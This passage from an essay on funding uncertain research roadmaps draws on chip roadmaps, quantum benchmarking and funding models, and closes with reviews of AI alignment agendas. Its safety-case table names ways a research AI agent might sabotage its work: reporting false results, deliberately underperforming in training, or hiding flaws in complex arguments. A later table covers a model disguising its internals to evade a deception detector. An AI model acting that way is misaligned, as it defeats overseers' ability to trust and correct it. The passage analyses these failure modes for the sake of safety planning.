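A written format can also make gaps harder to ignore. From the late 1990s to the mid-2010s, chip companies from several countries jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its tables had a column for each future year and a row for each technical requirement, such as the thickness of an insulating layer. A cell was white if a solution existed, yellow if companies knew of one but had not finished developing it, and red if nobody knew of one that could be manufactured. Engineers called the point where red cells filled a table the "red brick wall".

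Chipmakers overcame several well-known obstacles on the semiconductor industry's roadmap. One was the layer of insulation in transistors, which by the early 2000s was only a few atoms thick and leaked current. The roadmap called for a new material to replace silicon dioxide, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips that used one based on hafnium.

Engineers closed other gaps by a route that planners had not expected. Chipmakers print patterns on silicon with light, and finer patterns usually need shorter wavelengths. Around 2000, many planners expected to move from a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157. Suitable lenses proved very hard to make, and meanwhile engineers found they could print finer patterns at 193 nanometres by putting water between the lens and the silicon. The industry abandoned the 157-nanometre machines. Extreme ultraviolet light, which planners had once hoped to use in the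 mid-2000s, reached mass production only around 2019.

The industry never met some of the targets. The 2001 edition projected that parts of a processor would run at about 29 gigahertz in 2016. Processors that year ran at about 4 gigahertz because chips grew too hot at higher speeds, so designers improved performance in other ways, such as putting several processors on one chip. The industry also gave up its plan to move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres wide.

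These cases are well known, so they do not give a success rate for red cells. Calculating one would require following every red cell in an early edition. But they show that "no known solution" was often temporary when thousands of engineers could see exactly what they needed, since each red cell gave a numerical target. The invented roadmap could use the same colours for stage two, with a row for the share of a frontier model's activity that the readable parts explain.

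### Starting from the finished machine

The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative applies backward planning on a large scale. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, started it to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It defines a useful computer as one whose computational results are worth more than the machine costs to build and run. Quantum computers process information in qubits, delicate physical systems that make frequent errors, so a useful machine will probably need a great many qubits to correct one another.

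In stage A, which lasts about six months, each company describes the complete machine it intends to build. In stage B, which takes about a year, the company presents a research plan for building the machine, including the main risks and how it will reduce them. In stage C, an independent team of government and academic experts tests whether the hardware can do what the plan requires.

Requiring a company to start by laying out the complete machine reveals steps it could otherwise leave out, because experts can then ask about each part. For example, a laboratory with a few excellent qubits may not have considered how to wire and cool a million of them, or how to build an ordinary computer fast enough to identify errors before new ones arrive.

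DARPA chose about 18 companies for stage A in 2025 and announced that November that 11 of them, including IBM, Quantinuum and IonQ, had moved on to stage B. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached the last phase of an earlier programme with a similar purpose. A company that moves on has convinced sceptical experts that its plan might work, which is some evidence of feasibility, but nobody has yet built the machine. DARPA also had an advantage over a funder of the invented roadmap, because it could say in advance what the finished machine must do.

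### Listing the claims that still need support

For AI safety, the closest equivalent is a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for oil platforms and nuclear plants. The writers state a main claim, break it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each one, so readers can see which claims lack evidence.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. The paper's argument has four main claims, and the paper discusses what each still needs.

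| Claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | The agent might deliberately avoid trying its best strategies, so training never reinforces them |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | A dishonest agent might build an argument so complicated that nobody can locate the flaw |
| The agent stays honest while people use it | Its behaviour might change when it meets new kinds of task |
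| The company can tolerate a few dishonest answers | A small number of lies at the right moments might be enough to do serious harm |

These four claims are much more useful to a funder than "use debate to make AI safe". She can see that the second claim depends on a theoretical problem about complicated arguments, and she can pay a mathematician to work on it. She can also ask whether the four claims would be enough if they were all true. The sketch covers one kind of agent in one setting, and it is presented as an argument that further research might complete.

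A list of gaps helps only if people act on it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractor preparing the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The safety case also contained a wrong assessment of the hazard that probably caused the fire. A funder should therefore ask who has to close each gap, and what will happen if it is still open when the company wants to release the system.

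### Working backwards through stage four

Backward planning is the easiest of these methods to try on "use this to make superintelligent systems safe". The phrase has at least two readings, so the planner must first choose one. Suppose she takes it to mean that developers will refuse to release any model that sets off the deception detector. She then imagines a superintelligent system that has been in use for a year without deceiving anyone and works backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before.

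| What must have happened | Step it brings out | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The system stayed honest after release | Test it again whenever it learns something new or its developers update it | Deferred detail, if the detector is fast and reliable |
| Somebody was able to stop an unsafe release | Give a named person or body the power to refuse | Deferred detail, since other industries have such arrangements |
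| The developers accepted the detector's result | Decide how often the detector may miss deception | Open problem |
| The detector was silent because there was nothing to find | Show that the system could not disguise its internal activity | Open problem |
| The developers knew how often the detector missed deception in this system | Measure its misses when people may not recognise the deception themselves | Unformulated problem, until someone supplies a criterion |
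| The system did no harm before the test was over | Contain it during training and testing | Open problem |
| The developers had rejected earlier models | Decide how to build the next one without merely teaching it to pass | Open problem |

None of these seven steps appears on the roadmap, although the fifth needs the criterion that the funder already knew was missing. The last row leads to another step, which is to estimate how common deception is among the models the detector tests. Suppose the detector catches 90% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If half of the models that developers produce are deceptive, the chance that a model that passes is deceptive is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. If nine in ten are deceptive, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%. The same detector could therefore be fairly reassuring or almost useless, depending on that estimate. The planner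 might never have noticed this step if she had started from stage one and worked forwards.

She could now give the same starting sentence to someone from another field and compare their lists. But both would be working from a sentence somebody had already managed to write. That sentence mentions deception because people can describe that danger. If a superintelligent system could cause harm in a way nobody has a concept for, neither list would include it, and the overlap between them would not reveal the omission. Companies and governments spread the insecticide DDT widely before, as Slovic and colleagues put it, scientists "had even considered the possibility of the side effects". A premortem at that time would probably have raised worries about cost, supply and acute poisoning.

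All these methods depend on what people can already put into words. Unpacking needs parts that somebody can name, a red cell needs a requirement, and a safety case needs a claim before anyone can see that it has no support. The methods can turn a vague stage into a list of open problems and show where a criterion is missing, as in the fifth row, but finding the criterion itself takes research.

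## Funding a programme one stage at a time

When a roadmap's later stages are unspecified, a funder can pay for one stage, see what it reveals, and then decide whether to fund the next. Funders call each of these decision points a gate, where they can continue, change or stop the programme. With gates, the first grant can be worthwhile even when committing to every stage would be a mistake.

### What the option to stop is worth

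Suppose a programme has two stages. The first costs 1 and shows promise with probability 0.3. If it does, the second costs 10 and has a 0.5 chance of producing something worth 40. If the first stage shows no promise, the second is bound to fail. A funder who commits to both stages in advance can expect to lose 5:

0.3 × 0.5 × 40 − 11 = −5

If she stops whenever the first stage goes badly, she can expect to gain 2:

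−1 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 40 − 10) = 2

The difference of 7 is the second stage's cost of 10 multiplied by the 0.7 chance that she avoids paying it. The programme is worth pursuing even though it still has an 85% chance of failing.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general version. In their model, the funder pays as she goes, receives the benefit only if the programme finishes, and can stop at any moment. The eventual benefit follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. As she spends, she learns more about the benefit, and σ shrinks in proportion to the expected cost of finishing, *C*. She should continue as long as

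C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where *Y* follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the part of the curve at or above μ. If finishing will cost 10, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

Greater uncertainty lowers the threshold because the funder can abandon the programme if it goes badly and still benefit if it goes well. The threshold can even be negative, so it can be worth spending a little more to find out whether the finished product will be much better than what people already have, even if it would be worse on average.

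Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the rule to the American debate about making liquid fuel from coal. They thought politicians should ask whether the fuel looked good enough to justify "taking a further look", instead of asking whether to launch a crash programme to build a whole industry. They assumed that $10 billion in subsidies would reduce the standard deviation of the fuel's cost by $10 a barrel. On their figures, the government should start paying even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

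These results depend on the early stages being informative. Suppose that in the two-stage example the first stage looked promising 30% of the time whether or not the programme was going to work. The chance of final success would then be 0.15 whatever the first stage showed, and the second stage would cost 10 for an expected return of 6. The funder would never pay for the second stage, so she would have no reason to pay for the first. Stages one and two of the invented roadmap may be similarly uninformative about stage four. Roberts and Weitzman also assume that the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove, and they leave sudden breakthroughs out of their main model. Both assumptions are awkward for a stage that nobody has formulated, since its formulation might come from a single idea.

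### Which stage to do first

If a funder can choose the order of the stages, she should start with those that provide the most information for their cost. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, gives practical advice on this in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He used to begin with the easiest part of a project, then run into a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away most of his work.

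Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed. One costs 10 and fails 10% of the time, and the other costs 2 and fails half the time. If the second task is funded only when the first succeeds, starting with the expensive one has an expected cost of 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, and starting with the cheap one has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. In general, the task with the higher chance of failure per unit of cost should go first. That ratio is 0.01 for the expensive task and 0.25 for the cheap one.

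The task to do first isn't always the hardest one. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time with a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If he learns the result only at the end of each task, he should do the easy one first. That saves an average of 24 minutes, because there is a 10% chance that the easy task fails and he can skip the four-hour one, while starting with the hard task saves an average of 18. But if a failure can become obvious at any point during a task, it is slightly better to start with the hard one.

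The invented roadmap puts its most doubtful stage last, so the funder could pay for three stages before learning that the fourth is impossible. This order is justified because stage four depends on the detector from stage three. When the order can't be changed, Steinhardt recommends a quick test of each later part before anyone does the time-consuming work. For example, a researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and check them by hand. The researcher can also build a prototype in which one component "cheats", perhaps by using information that the real one would not have, to find out how well the rest could work.

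Researchers could test stage three in this way by building a small network by hand, so that they know what every part does, and designing it to deceive people in certain situations. If a second team cannot tell from a complete description of the parts when the network is deceiving someone, better methods of finding the parts will not help. For stage four, the funder could ask several people to assume a perfect detector and write down how developers would use it to make a superintelligent system safe. Suppose this study costs 1, the first three stages cost 30, and the study has a 20% chance of exposing a fatal flaw. The study would save 6 on average, provided the funder would stop if it exposed one. Finding no flaw would be weak reassurance, because the participants might all have missed the same thing.

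### Whether funders stop

The two-stage example assumed that the funder always stops after a bad result. If she instead continues after a bad result with probability *q*, her expected gain falls to 2 − 7*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 0.29. If she would continue more often than that, she should not make the first grant.

Experiments suggest that this danger is real. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to act as executives and give research money to one of a company's two divisions. He then told some of them that their choice had turned out badly and asked them to divide another $20 million between the divisions. They gave the failing division about $13 million, while students who had not made the original choice gave it about $9 million. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer described a company developing a plane that radar could not detect, just as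 a rival started selling a better one. When it had already spent $9 million, 41 of 48 people wanted to spend the last million. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 wanted to spend a million on the same plane.

People in these experiments were not spending their own money, but companies behave similarly. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms that had never developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a drug from phase 1 to phase 2, but their phase 2 results were worse, and fewer of their drugs reached phase 3 or approval. The pattern was stronger among small firms with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug. An institute founded to pursue one alignment agenda would be in the same position, so someone with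 other uses for the money should decide whether to fund each next stage.

It is hard to measure how often researchers stop at the right time. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino point out that outsiders rarely observe inventors' beliefs or what else they could be doing, and without knowing these, nobody can say whether a decision to quit was correct.

Some funders do end or change projects partway through. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, for each milestone they reached in developing craft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Kistler failed to raise the private money its agreement required, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. It then offered $170 million to another company, Orbital Sciences. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney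 (2020) documented how the American energy research agency ARPA-E changed projects' timelines and budgets in response to performance. The British research agency ARIA has cancelled a planned stage of an AI safety programme.

NASA could write clear milestones because everybody knew what it meant to deliver cargo. If a funder insists on equally clear milestones for a problem that hasn't been formulated, researchers may choose easy targets. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for several years and tolerates early failure, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives shorter grants for specified projects. Scientists funded by Hughes produced more highly cited papers than similar scientists with NIH grants, though the comparison could not rule out that Hughes had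 picked better scientists. For stage four, a funder might set a date to review the work and ask what the researchers have ruled out, without specifying in advance what they should find.

### The argument for not knowing the difficulties

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that too much foresight could prevent good projects from starting. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, built to pulp the local bamboo. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the region, and began to test other fast-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble.

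Hirschman generalised from cases like this. "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us", he wrote, so people underestimate their ability to solve problems and turn down projects they could complete. If they also underestimate the difficulties by about as much, the two errors cancel out and they go ahead. He called the second error the Hiding Hand. He regarded it as a temporary crutch for planners who lacked confidence, and warned that it could also lead them into failures.

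Hirschman's view of timing is nearly the opposite of Steinhardt's. He thought difficulties should not appear too early, because people try harder to overcome them after they have committed money and prestige. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble. Officials abandoned a groundnut scheme after a few years, but kept the Owen Falls hydroelectric station going and eventually found new customers for its power. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival did not prove it had been a good investment. Nobody knows what kind of difficulties stage four contains. Hirschman's advice suits those that people can overcome with enough effort, but Steinhardt's is better for those that might be insuperable, because commitment then only makes the failure more expensive.

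Hirschman based his principle on 11 projects. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg (2016) tested it on 2,062 dams, railways, roads and other large projects in 104 countries. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually have exceeded their forecasts by more than costs did. On average, costs were 39% above forecast and benefits were about 10% below. Of the 327 projects with figures for both, only 22% fitted the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg, later joined by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, called the more common pattern, in which ignorance hides both high costs and low benefits, the Malevolent Hiding Hand.

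In *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, Lepenies (2018) replied that a qualitative idea should not be judged by statistics at all. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, agreed that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but thought much of his approach was still valuable. In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) called the statistical test of Hirschman's idea a straw man because it ignored unintended effects and benefits over a project's whole life. Ika also analysed 161 World Bank projects and found that the Hiding Hand prevailed.

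In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) answered that Ika had relied on supervisors' memories of how well their own projects had gone. The supervisors rated them on a seven-point scale, and Ika counted four of the points as success, so random answers would have produced more successes than failures. Flyvbjerg also cited a review of transport projects in which wider effects, where they existed, typically added only 10–20% to the benefits, and he noted that the Pakistani paper mill later failed. But he accepted that the Hiding Hand operates in about a fifth of projects.

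Flyvbjerg's evidence is much better than Ika's on how forecasts usually go wrong, but it is less decisive on whether ignorance led people to start worthwhile projects. A project that planners expected to return 300 for a cost of 100 would still be worthwhile if it returned 270 for 139, although it would count against Hirschman in the test. Settling the question would require knowing which projects the planners would have rejected with accurate forecasts, and what those projects were worth.

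Hirschman worried that planners would refuse a large commitment if they saw its difficulties. Even if he was right about some dams and mills, a funder of the roadmap has little reason to stay ignorant of the difficulties. If she can begin with a small grant, she does not need to be confident about the later stages. She can still use his more practical suggestion that projects whose difficulties appear early should have sponsors with a long-term commitment, so that a first disappointment does not end them.

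### Backing several agendas at once

Suppose the funder can pay for the first stage of several agendas like the one in the two-stage example, and will then fund the second stage of one that shows promise. The table gives her expected gain in two cases. In the first, each agenda has a 0.3 chance of showing promise, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 0.5 chance that a common obstacle blocks them all, and otherwise each has a 0.6 chance of showing promise, so the overall chance for any single agenda is still 0.3.

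| First stages funded | Gain if agendas are independent | Gain if they share an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.8 | −1.0 |

Independent agendas are worth backing in parallel, up to a point. If agendas share an obstacle, funding a third or fourth costs more than it adds. Shared obstacles can be hard to notice. Steinhardt once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had enough information to see this within a couple of weeks.

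Parallel funding is also justified only when there is a deadline. If the funder had unlimited time and a supply of independent agendas, she could try them one after another until one showed promise. She would pay for 3.3 first stages on average and gain 6.7, more than any number in the table. The Manhattan Project did not have that time. Its managers built plants for three different methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium, because they did not know which would work soon enough. They also dropped options that disappointed them, including a gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944. Alignment researchers may also be short of time.

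Some researchers already divide their effort in this way. *Exploit or Explore* studied how structural biology laboratories, which work out the shapes of large molecules, chose among projects. The laboratories took into account what they could learn from uncertain projects. In simulations without this exploration, their output and citations fell substantially. Such laboratories can try many projects and soon see which are failing, so they learn where to move their effort much faster than a funder of alignment agendas could.

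### When failure harms other people

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, uncertainty makes a programme more attractive because a funder who stops loses only what she has spent. This reasoning fails if a bad result harms people before anyone can stop the programme. Suppose that in the two-stage example a failed second stage did harm worth 20 to people outside the programme. The funder's expected gain would still be 2, but the expected gain to everyone together would be 2 − 0.15 × 20 = −1.

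Weitzman and colleagues included pollution and damage to local communities in the cost of a barrel of synthetic fuel. Much of that harm would occur only if a full industry were built, so the government could avoid it by stopping earlier. Research on AI can do harm that stopping does not undo, because a team cannot take back a method it has published. A company might rely on a faulty deception detector and release a dangerous system, or a better understanding of models might help companies build more capable ones sooner.

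A harmful project is more likely to be funded when several funders can each decide to support it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 67%. Differences of opinion are useful when a project risks only the funders' money, because an unpopular idea needs just one supporter, but when the project puts other people at risk, the most optimistic funder decides for everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that each funder should give weight to the others' decisions to decline.

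Drug trials offer a partial remedy. In many large trials, a committee independent of the company examines the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping the trial to protect the volunteers. A similar body could oversee the roadmap's gates where failure would affect other people. The funder can reasonably approve stage one alone, because it uses a small model and puts little at risk besides her money. But if a company later proposes to release a superintelligent system because the detector found nothing, someone independent of both the company and the detector's funders should also be able to block the release.

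## Three reviews of alignment agendas

People who judge real alignment agendas often have to work out for themselves what the last stage is, whereas the funder of the invented roadmap can see all four stages. In three cases the judges published enough of their reasoning for others to check it. A grant-maker decided how much to give a research institute, a government agency decided whether to finish its own programme, and a campaigning organisation graded AI companies.

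### MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda

In 2016 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. The goal of MIRI's main agenda, Agent Foundations, was a complete mathematical description of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. One research problem on the agenda was logical uncertainty, or how to give a sensible probability to a mathematical statement that would take too long to prove. Another was how a program could reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

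It was hard to see how this theory would lead to safe AI. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours on the question and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. The best argument he could reconstruct had four steps:

1. Advanced AI systems will have huge effects, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how such a system should reason, its developers will make many mistakes.
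3. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. Developers therefore need that description first.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought this was a decent summary but rephrased the third step. He meant that some early design choices look small but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the early 1970s decision about how the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. The agenda's early problems were clear enough for mathematicians to work on, but it had no method for its last stage, in which developers would use the finished theory to design a real AI system.

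MIRI chose five recent results for the review. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result was unpublished and confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

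Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper won praise. Judging by the advisers' discussion, an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced the same amount in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, the most capable models are all built with deep learning, so the advisers were right to take that case seriously.

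Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. Few of its reasons for making the grant were predictions that the agenda would succeed. MIRI was early to describe the alignment problem, it brought people into a small field, and its staff had spent a lot of time helping with the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict, because few people were qualified to judge the work. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic.

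### Reviewers who were likely to be unimpressed

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion than they could spare. If that was true, the poor reviews were very weak evidence about its progress, and a funder who had given MIRI a 0.30 chance of having made real progress would have little reason to change that estimate after reading them.

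| Kind of reviewer | Chance of a poor review if progress is real | Chance of a poor review if it isn't | Estimate after a poor review | Estimate after an enthusiastic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often recognises progress | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Seldom recognises progress | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

A group with nothing to show could make the same prediction, so the prediction alone should not reassure anyone. Dewey later gave some evidence that the reviewers had understood the papers. They described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, as far as he could tell, and some singled out one paper as novel and impressive. People put off by MIRI's unusual style would probably have been more dismissive. But the reviewers could have understood the theorems without seeing what they might be good for.

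### From 20% to 10%

Dewey published his reasoning in 2017 and warned that parts of it were very likely mistaken. He doubted the agenda partly because he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known description, AIXI, assumes unlimited computing power. If the approach was going to work for advanced systems, he expected some early result to be useful for existing ones. He also expected a very promising agenda to have attracted more AI researchers. He knew that a lack of interest can mislead, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, though he thought it was good philosophy. But he based that opinion mostly on talks with a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously. He had no similar evidence that the agenda was good AI research, so he still counted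 the lack of interest against it.

These doubts left him with a credence of about 20% that the agenda would significantly help developers build aligned systems if it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. He thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and that MIRI's theory would add little if this worked. He therefore lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the right figure to use for decisions.

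Both figures assume that the theory reaches maturity, so neither measures the agenda's overall feasibility. They belong at the end of a chain estimate. If MIRI had a 0.3 chance of completing the theory in time, the 20% would become 6%. The reduction from 20% to 10% also shifts the question from whether the theory would work to whether the agenda is worth pursuing. A rival approach's success would make the agenda less worth pursuing without making the theory less likely to work. Dewey still wanted someone to fund the research at roughly its existing scale, since other funders were unlikely to and the work might turn out to be more important than it looked.

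Soares replied that engineers have often learned which tools to use from basic theory, but his examples, such as Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, are all remembered successes. Another reader raised the more troubling objection that the rival approach might look better only because far fewer people had examined and criticised it. Dewey acknowledged that his arguments for it were loose and that researchers had done little work on it. Reviewers can find faults in a theorem more easily than in a sketch, so a comparison like this can favour whichever agenda is less specified.

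### The second grant and the agenda's later course

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the amount it had declined to give in 2016. The main reason was that one outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone can prove them. This was the fifth result, which no outside academic had reviewed the year before. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement of MIRI.

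Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can justify a grant, but one enthusiastic review is weaker evidence than it seems, because a funder who keeps asking will eventually find somebody who likes almost any agenda. If reviewers seldom recognise progress, as in the second row of the table, one enthusiastic review raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.46. If ten such reviewers judge independently and only one is enthusiastic, the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.23, because the nine poor reviews outweigh the good one. Open Philanthropy did, however, have reasons to trust this reviewer more than most.

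In December 2020 MIRI announced that a mostly private line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. That assessment did not apply to its older Agent Foundations research, which a small team continued. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It moved its main effort to policy and public communication, and the Agent Foundations team left later that year.

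This outcome is consistent with the reviewers' doubts but doesn't prove them right. MIRI thought the time was too short, and its theory might have helped developers who had another thirty years. But a roadmap is feasible only if it can be completed in time, and the advisers had said the agenda was least likely to help if deep learning succeeded early. Nobody knows what the extra researchers would have achieved if Open Philanthropy had offered the full amount in 2016.

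### Safeguarded AI

The British research agency ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. The programme's first director explained the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). Testers can discover that an AI system is unsafe, but if they find no problem, they have learned little about the situations they did not try. David Dalrymple therefore proposed a "gatekeeper". Developers would deploy a system only if they had a proof that its chance of causing harm stayed below a stated limit under a whole range of starting conditions. The plan had roughly four stages:

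1. Create a language for describing part of the world, such as a power grid, and what would count as harm there, together with a program that checks proofs.
2. Adapt frontier models to write these descriptions, train controllers and search for proofs about them.
3. Use a system with such a guarantee in a valuable real application.
4. Build a worldwide scientific consensus that this is a workable route to advanced AI, so that competing developers have reason to agree to follow it.

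Dalrymple called the last stage his "most aspirational theory of change", but he specified it far better than "use this to make superintelligent systems safe". The consensus would have to include a safe route that takes less than 15 years and meanwhile earns more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could. An appendix models two players who each choose between the safe design and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning with mainstream AI without an accident is worth 1. The model assumes a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and a 0.6% chance with the safe design. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival wins 5% of the time. If the safe route takes ten years and meanwhile earns about 17% of the usual profit, a player can expect the following.

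| Own choice | If the other player chooses the safe design | If the other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by making the same choice as the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. An agreement to use the safe design would be stable, but so would a race. On these numbers, a player should choose the safe design only if she thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to do so. Success in the first three stages could therefore make an agreement rational without bringing it about.

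The result also depends on what the players believe about accidents. If a player thinks mainstream AI has less than about a 34% chance of an accident, and the other assumptions stay the same, she does better by racing, even against someone who has chosen the safe design. Dalrymple used 50% as a deliberately unconfident guess and showed how the game changes with other values. He also hoped that rivals would use the programme's tools to check each other's proofs. This would help them trust an agreement once they had made one, but persuading them to make it was a hidden step.

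### Why ARIA cancelled a stage

For the second stage, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It then stopped the selection in November 2025, close to the application deadline. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon appear anyway.

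Dalrymple had told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer, who was not running the programme, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said this option had not occurred to him. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive, so ARIA stopped before paying for the expensive part.

In May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, gave two reasons in *Safeguarded AI* for the change of plan. Frontier AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA had moved the £18 million to the tools in stage one. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

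The 2024 thesis disclosed the first dependence only in part. Dalrymple said throughout that he would build on frontier models, but he did not say that other developers' progress might make his second stage unnecessary, or how much progress would be enough. The bet on such progress was reasonable by the time ARIA made it. Ammann's reading list includes a November 2025 *Nature* paper on AI that writes formal proofs at the level of the mathematical Olympiad. Some AI companies are making a similar bet about alignment research as a whole. For ARIA, though, better proofs cannot make up for a poor description of the world. A proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable is only as good as the mathematical model of the grid.

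The second dependence was much easier to see, because the 2024 thesis names the agreement, lists conditions for it and models the incentives. But it gives no probability of the agreement happening and no date for checking whether it has become more or less likely. Dalrymple ended by asking how to start each part of the work, how the teams should communicate, and whether the programme would attract strong enough people to Britain. In August 2024 Dalrymple added a section on international collaboration, proposing joint workshops, research visits and shared information. These could help scientists reach a consensus, but governments and companies would still have to act on it.

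Ammann is more open about what her thesis depends on. Her first open question is how much the programme can rely on AI agents, and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams in the new cybersecurity project will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build. The builders will therefore find out about some failures within months. The programme's goal is also smaller. Verified software would protect people against some dangerous uses of AI, but supporters who cared most about a worldwide agreement on safe AI should no longer expect this programme to deliver one.

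### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses the companies that are trying to build superintelligent systems. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts gave them letter grades in six areas. One area, existential safety, concerns preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It has four indicators:

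- whether the company has published a credible, detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe;
- whether it monitors and controls its own models when staff use them internally;
- how much relevant safety research it publishes;
- how much it supports outside researchers.

Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

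| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
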